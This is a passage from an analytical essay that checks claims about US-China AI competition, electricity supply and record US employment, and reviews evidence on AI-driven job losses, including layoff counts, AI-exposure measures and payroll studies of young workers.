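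Congress may tighten the controls again. *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions bills on Blackwell chips and on tracking where chips go. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, agreed that the sales had endangered national security and blamed the administration for allowing them.

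### Whether selling chips to China helps the United States

Huang argues that a complete ban would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and push them to improve, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He has an obvious interest in the sales, having once valued China's AI market at $50 billion. But members of the Trump administration make the same argument, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

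Opponents reply that China is short of compute and cannot make up the shortage soon. Exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The exports would also have helped Chinese laboratories catch up with the best American models.

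The evidence favours the opponents, at least for this decade. Huawei is short of memory and chipmaking machines, not customers, and extra demand would do little to get it either one quickly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Beijing has also shown that it will not let its companies become dependent on American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks it turned away most H200s to build demand for Chinese chips. Huang's argument is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may have solved some of these problems and a decade of protected sales would have paid for the work.

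### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports.

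Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026). Major releases have continued under this requirement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, less than three weeks after the ministry's proposal. But China's lead in open-weight models now depends partly on officials continuing to approve their release.

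### Electricity in the two countries

The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, and China generated about 10,100 TWh in 2024, around 2.3 times as much. China is also adding more capacity. Its National Energy Administration reported about 430 gigawatts (GW) of additions in 2024, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 49 GW in the United States.

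Those capacity figures overstate China's advantage, because most of the new plants were solar and wind, which produce far less over a year than their maximum output suggests. Actual generation, which avoids this problem, grew by roughly 600 TWh in China in 2024 and by about 120 TWh in America. China's increase was more than three times what all American data centres used.

American electricity output is at or near a record, as Trump told O'Donnell, but China would be winning the AI race if electricity decided it. Abundant power makes it easier for China to rely on worse chips. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. A new Nvidia chip draws around 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, but does the work of about four H100s. China has enough power to use four times as much electricity for the same computing, but it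 still has to obtain the chips.

### "Twice the electric as we currently produce"

Trump told Llamas that AI companies needed twice the electricity that the whole country produces. The country produces 4,400 TWh a year, which is an average of about 500 GW, since a plant running at 1 GW all year produces 8.76 TWh. Twice that output is 8,800 TWh a year, or an average of about 1,000 GW.

In a December 2024 report for the US Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028.

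| Electricity used by all US data centres | TWh a year | Trump's figure is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, estimate | 176 | 50 |
| 2028, low projection | 325 | 27 |
| 2028, high projection | 580 | 15 |

Data centres use more electricity now than in 2023, but even if their use had doubled, Trump's figure would still be 25 times too large. These totals also include data centres that store email and stream films, so the error for AI alone is bigger.

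The 1,000 GW figure can also be checked against chip production. That much power would run 500 million Nvidia chips at 2 kilowatts each. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million this year, and at that rate it would need about 85 years to make 500 million.

Trump could have meant the power that companies would like to use one day. By late 2025, Texas's grid operator alone had requests for more than 200 GW from large users, well over twice its record demand. But a request costs little, and developers often approach several utilities about the same project, so most of that demand will never materialize. A simpler explanation is that the figure grew as Trump repeated it. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum that the United States needed to double its energy for AI, which would mean adding as much as it already had. In February 2026 he said AI companies needed twice the national output for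 themselves.

The version he gave Punchbowl News, that one data centre can need more electricity than the entire nation uses, is further from the truth. A 1 GW data centre is among the largest in the world, and at full capacity it would use 0.2% of American electricity. About 1,000 of them would use twice the nation's output.

### A power plant for every building

Trump's solution was for each new building to have its own power plant. Normally a developer asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and plants can carry the load, and the utility may have to build a substation or a new line first. This can take years. A developer in a hurry can instead install gas turbines or fuel cells on its own land, but it then needs a gas supply, an emissions permit, a place in the queue for turbines, and backup for when a turbine breaks down. Many sites therefore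 want to run on their own plant at first and connect to the grid later, as xAI did at its first Colossus site in Memphis.

The administration's plan gives fast approval to power plants built for data centres and lets their owners sell spare power to the grid. Without it, Trump told Punchbowl, "we wouldn't have one building being built", The Next Web reports. That is false, since nearly all of the country's data centres were built to run on grid power. In early 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 data centres that planned to generate their own electricity, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, or about 30% of all planned data centre capacity. Trump was describing a real and growing practice, but it is still a minority one, and many of those plants may never open.

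The companies' promises are also looser than he described. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring or buy" the power they need and to pay for the grid upgrades it requires. A company can keep that promise by buying electricity from a new plant hundreds of miles away, without generating any itself.

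The pledge responds to public anger about electricity bills. American households paid an average of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and about 17 cents in 2025, a rise of roughly 30%. Consumer prices rose by about 25% over the same years, so most of the increase was inflation. Data centres can lower bills by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases.

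The effect is the opposite where spare capacity has run out. PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. It pays power plants to be available at peak demand, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in mid-2024 to about $270 for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second year's cost, or 63%, to data centres, including some not yet built. Local opposition has also grown, and New York has paused large data centres across the state.

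### Who uses AI more

No large random survey has measured AI adoption by Chinese and American firms in the same way and at the same time. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American businesses were using AI at the end of 2025, but most of those businesses are very small, and China publishes nothing comparable. A 2024 survey of managers in many countries by the software company SAS found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, although more of the American organisations had fully implemented it (24% against 19%). That suggests wider experimentation in China and slightly deeper use in the United States, but managers may exaggerate, and the 2024 figures may be out of date.

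American companies earn much more from AI than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI firms have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. But revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because the models are cheap and anyone can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer.

Chinese open-weight models have also overtaken American ones in downloads. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. American models accounted for 15.8%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since a single copy may serve a million people or never run at all. Hugging Face reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning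 to train some. If that continues, the popularity of Chinese models could eventually help sell Chinese chips.

China's lead in industrial robots is much larger. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. China has far more factory workers, which explains part of the difference. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and use little AI, so they are better evidence that China can automate factories, and later put AI into machines, than that it leads in AI today.

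### Researchers

China trains more of the leading AI researchers, but the United States has employed more of them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. Yet 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

The American advantage in employment was already shrinking. Three years earlier, 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China. If the trend continued after 2022, China may have caught up by now. Two bank reports from May 2026 are consistent with this but do not prove it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a "deep bench of AI engineering talent" among China's strengths, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), using figures from The Economist, describes both countries as leaders in top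 AI research.

### The two countries compared

| Item | United States | China | Who is ahead, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022, by location | 72% of the world total | About 10% | US, about 7 to 1 |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | US, about 14 to 1 |
| Compute produced by the leading chip designer, 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents | 880,000 | US, about 26 to 1 |
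| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,100 TWh | China, 2.3 to 1 |
| New generating capacity, 2024 | About 49 GW | About 430 GW | China, about 9 to 1 |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 65% | 83% | China, by 18 points (weak evidence) |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | Six firms, with about 10% as much | US, about 10 to 1 |
| Downloads of open-weight models, year to August 2025 | 15.8% | 17.1% | China, slightly |
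| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 | China, nearly 9 to 1 |
| Leading AI researchers by first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% | China, 2.6 to 1 |
| Leading AI researchers by workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% | US, 1.5 to 1, and shrinking |

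## Whether record employment shows that AI is not killing jobs

When Llamas pressed Trump about job losses, Trump said a statistic had just come out showing that more people were working than at any time in the country's 250 years. That was roughly true in February, though it depended on which official survey one used. But his argument also assumes that employment could not be at a record high if AI were killing jobs. That assumption is false for most of what people mean by "killing jobs".

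### How employment can rise while AI removes jobs

AI can displace workers while the total number of people in work still rises. In a hypothetical town with 10,000 jobs, employers cut 400 jobs over a year because AI can now do the work, and 900 for ordinary reasons such as shops closing. They also create 1,400 jobs, 50 of which exist only because of AI.

| | With AI | The same year without AI |
|---|---|---|
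| Jobs at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Jobs cut because of AI | 400 | 0 |
| Jobs cut for other reasons | 900 | 900 |
| New jobs | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| Jobs at the end | 10,100 | 10,450 |

The mayor can truthfully announce record employment. But AI has displaced 400 workers and created 50 jobs, so the town has 350 fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. If AI had created 600 jobs, it would have raised total employment, but the same 400 workers would still have lost their jobs.

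People who say AI is killing jobs may mean that it is displacing workers, or that fewer people have jobs than would without it. Both can be true when employment is at a record high. The record disproves only the claim that AI has already caused total employment to fall.

### Was employment at a record?

The US government counts workers in two ways. In the payroll survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects staff numbers from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies every month. In the household survey, the Census Bureau asks about 60,000 households who is working. The payroll survey measures monthly changes more precisely, but unlike the household survey, it counts someone with two jobs twice and leaves out farm workers and many of the self-employed.

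When Trump spoke to Llamas, the newest figures were nearly four weeks old and covered December 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported 163.99 million people in work in the household survey, more than in any other month of 2025. The payroll survey showed 159.53 million jobs, 67,000 fewer than in September. The shortfall dated from October, when government payrolls shrank by 174,000 and private ones barely changed. Trump's claim was therefore true by the household survey and narrowly false by the payroll survey.

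A week after the interview, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the January figures and its annual correction, which adjusts its payroll estimates to match near-complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records.

| Payroll jobs | As known on 4 February 2026 | As corrected on 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 159.59 million | 158.55 million |
| December 2025 | 159.53 million | 158.50 million |
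| January 2026 | Not yet published | 158.63 million |

The correction removed about a million jobs from the December total and cut the gain for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. But January payrolls were a record on the corrected figures, which the Bureau published a week after Trump claimed a record.

The household figure was also too high. Statisticians scale up the survey's answers to match an estimate of the country's population, so an error in that estimate carries over to the employment figure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), newer population estimates would lower the December employment figure by 1.4 million. The Bureau does not revise earlier months when it makes this change, so its tables seem to show employment falling from 164.0 million in December 2025 to 163.6 million in October 2026. After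 subtracting 1.4 million from the December figure, employment rose by about a million.

NBC's fact-checkers accepted Trump's claim, but Axios reports that they also called 2025 the worst year for job creation since 2003, outside recessions. Trump repeated the claim at a Saudi investment conference on 27 March, and Jacobson (2026) rated it "Half-True" in *Trump says more Americans are working today than ever*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Payrolls had slipped slightly in February, so January still held the record. Jacobson's larger objection was that population growth drives the total, which is why economists don't consider it meaningful. The Associated Press checked the claim again in August, when the latest figures showed a record of nearly 159 million for June. It rated the claim "True, but this needs context" in The Journal's *Trump boasts about the economy but there's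 more to the story* (2026).

These verdicts differ less than they seem to, because payrolls have grown so slowly that a single month's gain or loss can make Trump's claim true or false.

### Population growth and the share of people in work

The number of American jobs has risen in 65 of the last 80 years, according to the Associated Press, so most presidents can claim a record most of the time. A growing population needs more shops, schools and hospitals, and supplies the people to staff them.

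The number of people in work can reach a record even as the share of the population in work falls. In the household survey figures first published for January 2026, the number in work was 164.5 million, up 689,000 from a year earlier. But the population aged 16 and over grew by 2.3 million, so the share in work fell from 60.1% to 59.8%. Keeping the share steady would have taken about 1.4 million more people in work, twice the actual increase.

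That share also falls when more people reach retirement age, so economists often prefer the prime-age employment-population ratio, which is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. It was 80.7% in February 2026, below the record of 81.9% in early 2000. About 130 million Americans are in that age range, so matching the record would require roughly 1.5 million more of them to have jobs.

The ratio is still high by historical standards. Employ America's *Labor Market Recap January 2026* (2026) put it at 80.9% in January, the best of the current business cycle, and called it the group's favourite measure of the labour market's health. In defending Trump's claim, the White House pointed Jacobson to another statistic, the share of prime-age people who have a job or are looking for one. That share was 83.9% in February, also below its record of 84.6%. It is less relevant to Trump's claim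 because it includes the unemployed.

By August 2026, the Associated Press put job growth in 2025 at 9,700 a month, compared with an average of 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Employment can still reach a record in a year of such weak growth, because a record requires only one more job than the previous peak.

### The jobs report of 4 December 2026

The newest report shows that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that the government also lowered September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025. October's payroll total was almost certainly a record, so November's slightly lower total makes "more than ever" false again by that count, though the margin is far too small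 to matter.

Some economists see weak hiring. In *A weakening labor market*, written for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, Gould calculates that employers added an average of only 47,000 jobs a month over three months. Gould says unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because workers left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described a "low hire, low fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff but hire few new people.

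Others see an economy at full employment. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" and was unconcerned by the fall in payrolls. Weinberg argues that the economy can't create many jobs when most people who want one already have one and the labour force is shrinking.

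Officially, the labour force was about 1 million smaller in November than a year earlier. But in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) points out that new population estimates caused this drop. He uses an experimental official series that applies the new estimates to earlier months too. In that series the labour force grew by 337,000, still much less than the more than 1 million it gained the year before.

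Wages count against Weinberg's reading. Employers desperate for staff would normally bid up pay, but hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Weak hiring can't be the whole explanation either, because it would normally raise unemployment, which has fallen from 4.5% in November 2025. Berger's view lies between the two and fits the figures better. The supply of workers is growing so slowly that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month will keep unemployment steady, and an occasional month of losses is normal.

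### How much displacement the totals could hide

Trump's argument is some evidence against the most alarming claims about AI and jobs. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November. If AI had put another 5 million people out of work and they were still looking, the unemployment rate would be about 7%. If they had stopped looking, they wouldn't be counted as unemployed, but the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs should have fallen. It was 80.7% in both December 2025 and November 2026.

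Figures for office workers also suggest that AI has not yet put a large share of them out of work. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment fell from 2.9% in January to 2.6% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Professional and business services, a sector that includes law firms and consultancies as well as cleaners and temporary staff, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October.

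Record employment figures are much weaker evidence against small job losses than against large ones. If AI removed 20,000 jobs a month, that would be 240,000 a year, enough to ruin many careers but only 0.15% of all payroll jobs. The smallest monthly change the payroll survey can reliably detect is about 122,000, and for the household survey it is about 650,000.

The AI boom may also be offsetting some of the job losses AI causes. Furman estimates that building data centres, together with the rise in share prices, has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. AI could therefore have put half a million others out of work and left the unemployment rate no higher than it would have been without AI.

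Total employment can also rise while particular groups do badly. In 2025, health care added about 33,000 jobs a month while the whole economy added 15,000, according to figures published in February. Outside health care, payrolls shrank by more than 200,000 over the year. In the three months to October 2026, the information sector, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and film studios, lost 33,000 jobs while total payrolls rose by about 400,000, according to the figures available at the time. Neither example shows that AI was responsible. Scheid (2026) reported for S&P Global in January that younger workers were having near-historic trouble finding jobs while the market for prime-age workers remained strong.

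The household survey counts people as employed if they did any paid work during the survey week. A programmer who loses a full-time job to AI and then delivers food for six hours a week still counts as employed, so the loss doesn't show up in the employment total or the unemployment figures. To find such losses, researchers have to look at the companies that blame AI for layoffs and at the occupations whose tasks AI can do.

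### Other causes of slow job growth

Slow job growth does not prove that AI is killing jobs either. The Associated Press attributes the slowdown partly to high interest rates, Trump's immigration crackdown and the retirement of the baby boomers.

High interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies expand and hire less. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest figures to interest rates and inflation. Immigration and retirement affect how many people are available to hire. If the labour force grows by 337,000 a year, as in the series Berger uses, about 27,000 new jobs a month keep unemployment at 4%. When it was growing by a million a year, the economy needed about 80,000. Comparing today's job growth with that of 2023 and 2024 therefore exaggerates how much the demand for workers has weakened.

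The federal government also cut about 277,000 jobs between January and December 2025. Payrolls outside health care fell by less than that over the year, so the rest of the economy, including state and local governments, added a few jobs on balance.

AI may still have contributed. If many companies used AI to cover for people who leave, instead of replacing them, hiring would fall without layoffs, and the economy would look much like the one Long describes. But the timing fits poorly with AI as the main cause. Job growth was weakest in 2025. It recovered to 92,000 jobs a month in the first half of 2026, according to the Associated Press, and averaged 58,000 over the six months to November, while AI models improved rapidly and more Americans used them.

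## What the data show about jobs lost to AI

Llamas cited Amazon when he told Trump that AI was killing jobs. "AI has already started to take jobs because the technology's there," Llamas said, in a part of the interview that NBC left out of its evening news, according to Tampa Free Press' *Trump Claps Back At NBC News Host*. National employment totals are too coarse to show whether he was right. Better evidence comes from companies' explanations of their layoffs and from data on occupations in which AI can do much of the work.

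### Amazon's 30,000 job cuts

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more on 28 January 2026, a week before the interview. GeekWire reported that together they were the largest workforce reduction in the company's history. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees when it last published a figure, in early 2023, so the cuts amounted to roughly 9% of its corporate staff. They were only about 2% of its total workforce because, as DW pointed out, most of its employees work in warehouses.

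Amazon's managers gave differing accounts of AI's part in this. In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told employees that because of AI the company would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today". He expected other types of jobs to grow but the corporate workforce to shrink overall within a few years, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In the October memo on Amazon's website, head of human resources Beth Galetti called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and said it was a reason to be "organized more leanly". In the January memo (Amazon, 2026), she wrote about removing layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI.

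Jassy then told investors that the October cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed the company's culture and overly fast growth, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. He may have wanted to avoid a backlash, but his explanation is plausible. Amazon's workforce doubled during the pandemic, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2023, when AI could do much less office work.

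AI may also have led companies to lay off people whose work it doesn't do. Amazon spends billions of dollars a year on data centres, and a company can cover some of that expense by employing fewer people. Andy Challenger, an executive at a firm that tracks layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). But Jassy said Amazon's October cuts weren't really about money either.

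Amazon was therefore a weaker example than Llamas implied. Its chief executive expected AI to shrink the office workforce, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 30,000 jobs had been cut because of AI by February.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger's firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts American employers announced and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave. It added AI to its list of reasons in 2023.

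| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | About 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| May 2026, the record month | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The figures for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 are from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and the autumn figures are from its *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The May record is from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023.

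The cuts blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 are small for an economy with about 159 million jobs, equal to about one job in 1,100. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job openings and turnover. The cuts blamed on AI averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1% of that total, and even in May they were only about 2%.

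AI's share of announced job cuts has grown quickly, partly because employers are announcing fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that employers announced 1.17 million cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 and 692,510 in the same months of 2026. Government cuts alone fell by 92%. If the total had stayed at 1.17 million, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 12% instead of 21%. AI was a minor reason in 2025, when employers blamed store and department closings for 178,531 cuts through November and restructuring for 128,255, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

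### Why the count may be too high or too low

An executive who blames layoffs on AI sounds forward-looking and avoids looking like a bad manager for having hired too many people or lost customers. In an interview with NPR (2026), Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, called AI a convenient excuse for mass layoffs. Challenger's firm does not check whether employers' explanations for layoffs are true.

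Amazon's two rounds of layoffs show how much the count of jobs lost to AI can depend on how employers word their announcements. In October 2025, when Galetti's memo mentioned AI, employers blamed it for 31,039 cuts, more than half of the year's AI total, according to Fortune (2025). Amazon's 14,000 cuts may be among them. In January 2026, when her memo left AI out, employers blamed it for only 7% of announced cuts, or about 7,600, so most of Amazon's 16,000 can't have been in that month's AI count, although both rounds were part of the same reorganisation.

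The count also treats planned cuts as layoffs and does not separate those due soon from those due years later. CME Group (2026) advises readers to treat it with caution. In November the household goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. That plan probably accounts for much of the increase in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters and where announced cuts rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier.

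But the count misses jobs that disappear without an announcement. If an accounting firm that usually hires 50 graduates a year hires 30 because AI can do some of their work, 20 jobs disappear without a layoff. Lichtenberg says the count leaves out losses such as hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave. A company that fears bad publicity can also cut jobs because of AI and give another reason.

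Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs have tried to estimate the losses without relying on what employers say. In June they calculated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, after subtracting the jobs it creates there. They found the effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Their estimate is close to the monthly average in Challenger's count, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because Challenger's count doesn't subtract the jobs AI creates.

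### How researchers measure AI exposure

Researchers look for jobs lost without an announcement by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

The most widely used measure of an occupation's exposure to AI comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper that Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors published in *Science* in 2024. They took lists of tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. People and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. In the version most later studies use, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores. If a clerk has ten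 tasks, and four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the clerk's exposure is 0.6.

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure and divide them into five groups. Software developers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists rank high, and cleaners rank low.

A high score does not show whether AI will replace the people in an occupation or make them more productive. Anthropic's Economic Index helps a little, because it records what people actually ask Claude to do. Claude sorts the conversations into automation, in which it does the task for the user (such as writing a finished program), and augmentation, in which it works with the user (such as commenting on a draft). But the index covers only one company's customers, and the same conversation could save an employee an hour or replace a junior colleague.

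### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. To avoid mistaking ADP's own growth for new jobs, they follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month.

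Among workers of all ages, the researchers found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

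The shortfall comes from hiring, which companies have cut more for young people in exposed jobs than for those in other jobs. Young workers already in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were firing them to make way for AI. The gap in base pay between the two groups has hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

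The losses also vary with how AI is used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed automation, augmentation and overall use of Claude together to separate how each relates to employment growth. For 22- to 25-year-olds, growth was about 10% weaker in occupations with one standard deviation more automation (a typical distance from the average). This difference shrank steadily with age. More augmentation went with slightly stronger growth for workers over 40. The economists suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

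The gap is large for the young workers affected but small for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would equal only about 1% of the jobs in the sample. Some of these young people will also have found other work.

### Separating AI from a company's other troubles

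Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI at the same company in the same month. They do this because many young people in exposed jobs might work for firms that are losing customers, in which case their employment would fall even if AI had nothing to do with it.

They start by counting the young workers in each exposure group at each company every month. In the model they then fit, the expected number at company *f*, in exposure group *q* and month *t*, has roughly the form

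exp(*α*<sub>*ft*</sub> + *β*<sub>*fq*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*qt*</sub>)

The term *α* accounts for anything that changes a company's employment of young workers by the same proportion across all jobs in a given month, such as a fall in sales. The term *β* accounts for the company's usual mix of jobs, since a software firm employs more programmers than a hotel. The term *γ* is the remaining change over time in employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones.

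Suppose a company has 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs. After a bad year, 72 remain in the exposed jobs and 90 in the less exposed ones. In the model, the 10% fall in the less exposed jobs is the effect of the bad year. The exposed group would also have fallen to 90 without AI or some other difference between the jobs. It has 18 fewer workers than that, so the relative decline is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

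With this method, the economists found a relative decline of 13% in data to July 2025, and 16% in the version of their paper current when Trump spoke to Llamas. On 9 February 2026, five days after the interview, the economists reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 once they allow for changes at each company. They concluded that something other than AI had probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The later start makes AI a more believable cause of the rest of the decline, because few companies could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

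This part of the evidence has since weakened. For the August 2026 revision, the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. The comparison within companies still pointed to a decline, but its size and precision now varied with the sample. The economists now emphasise the simple 19% shortfall instead, which does not account for a company's other troubles. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledged that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

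Even at its most precise, the method cannot remove the effect of a shock that hits the same kind of job at every company. If employers everywhere decided in 2023 that they had too many junior programmers, that would appear in the model as a difference between exposed and less exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher rates could explain a decline that seems to follow AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. When they compare occupations with similar sensitivity, the gap barely changes. It also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it comes from data before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and does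 not distinguish young workers from old ones.

The economists' estimates hardly changed when they removed computer occupations from the data, or when they removed technology firms instead. This suggests that the gap is not solely due to technology companies hiring far too many people in 2021 and 2022 and correcting for it in the following years.

They use the same test to answer the objection about tax. Until 2022 American companies could deduct the whole cost of developing software from their taxable profits in the year they spent the money. A change in the law then made them spread the deduction over several years, which made programmers more expensive to employ. But the rule can't explain much of a gap that persists outside technology. In July 2025 Congress also restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, and the gap has widened since.

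Over-hiring during the pandemic could still have affected office jobs outside technology. Young employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the most exposed jobs to roughly their 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They have fallen about 17 points further since. A correction should have stopped once relative employment was back to normal, which is a good argument against over-hiring as the main cause, though not a conclusive one, because companies can overcorrect.

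### Education and remote work

The next table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth. Each row shows how far employment growth in the most exposed occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026, after adjusting for one other difference between occupations.

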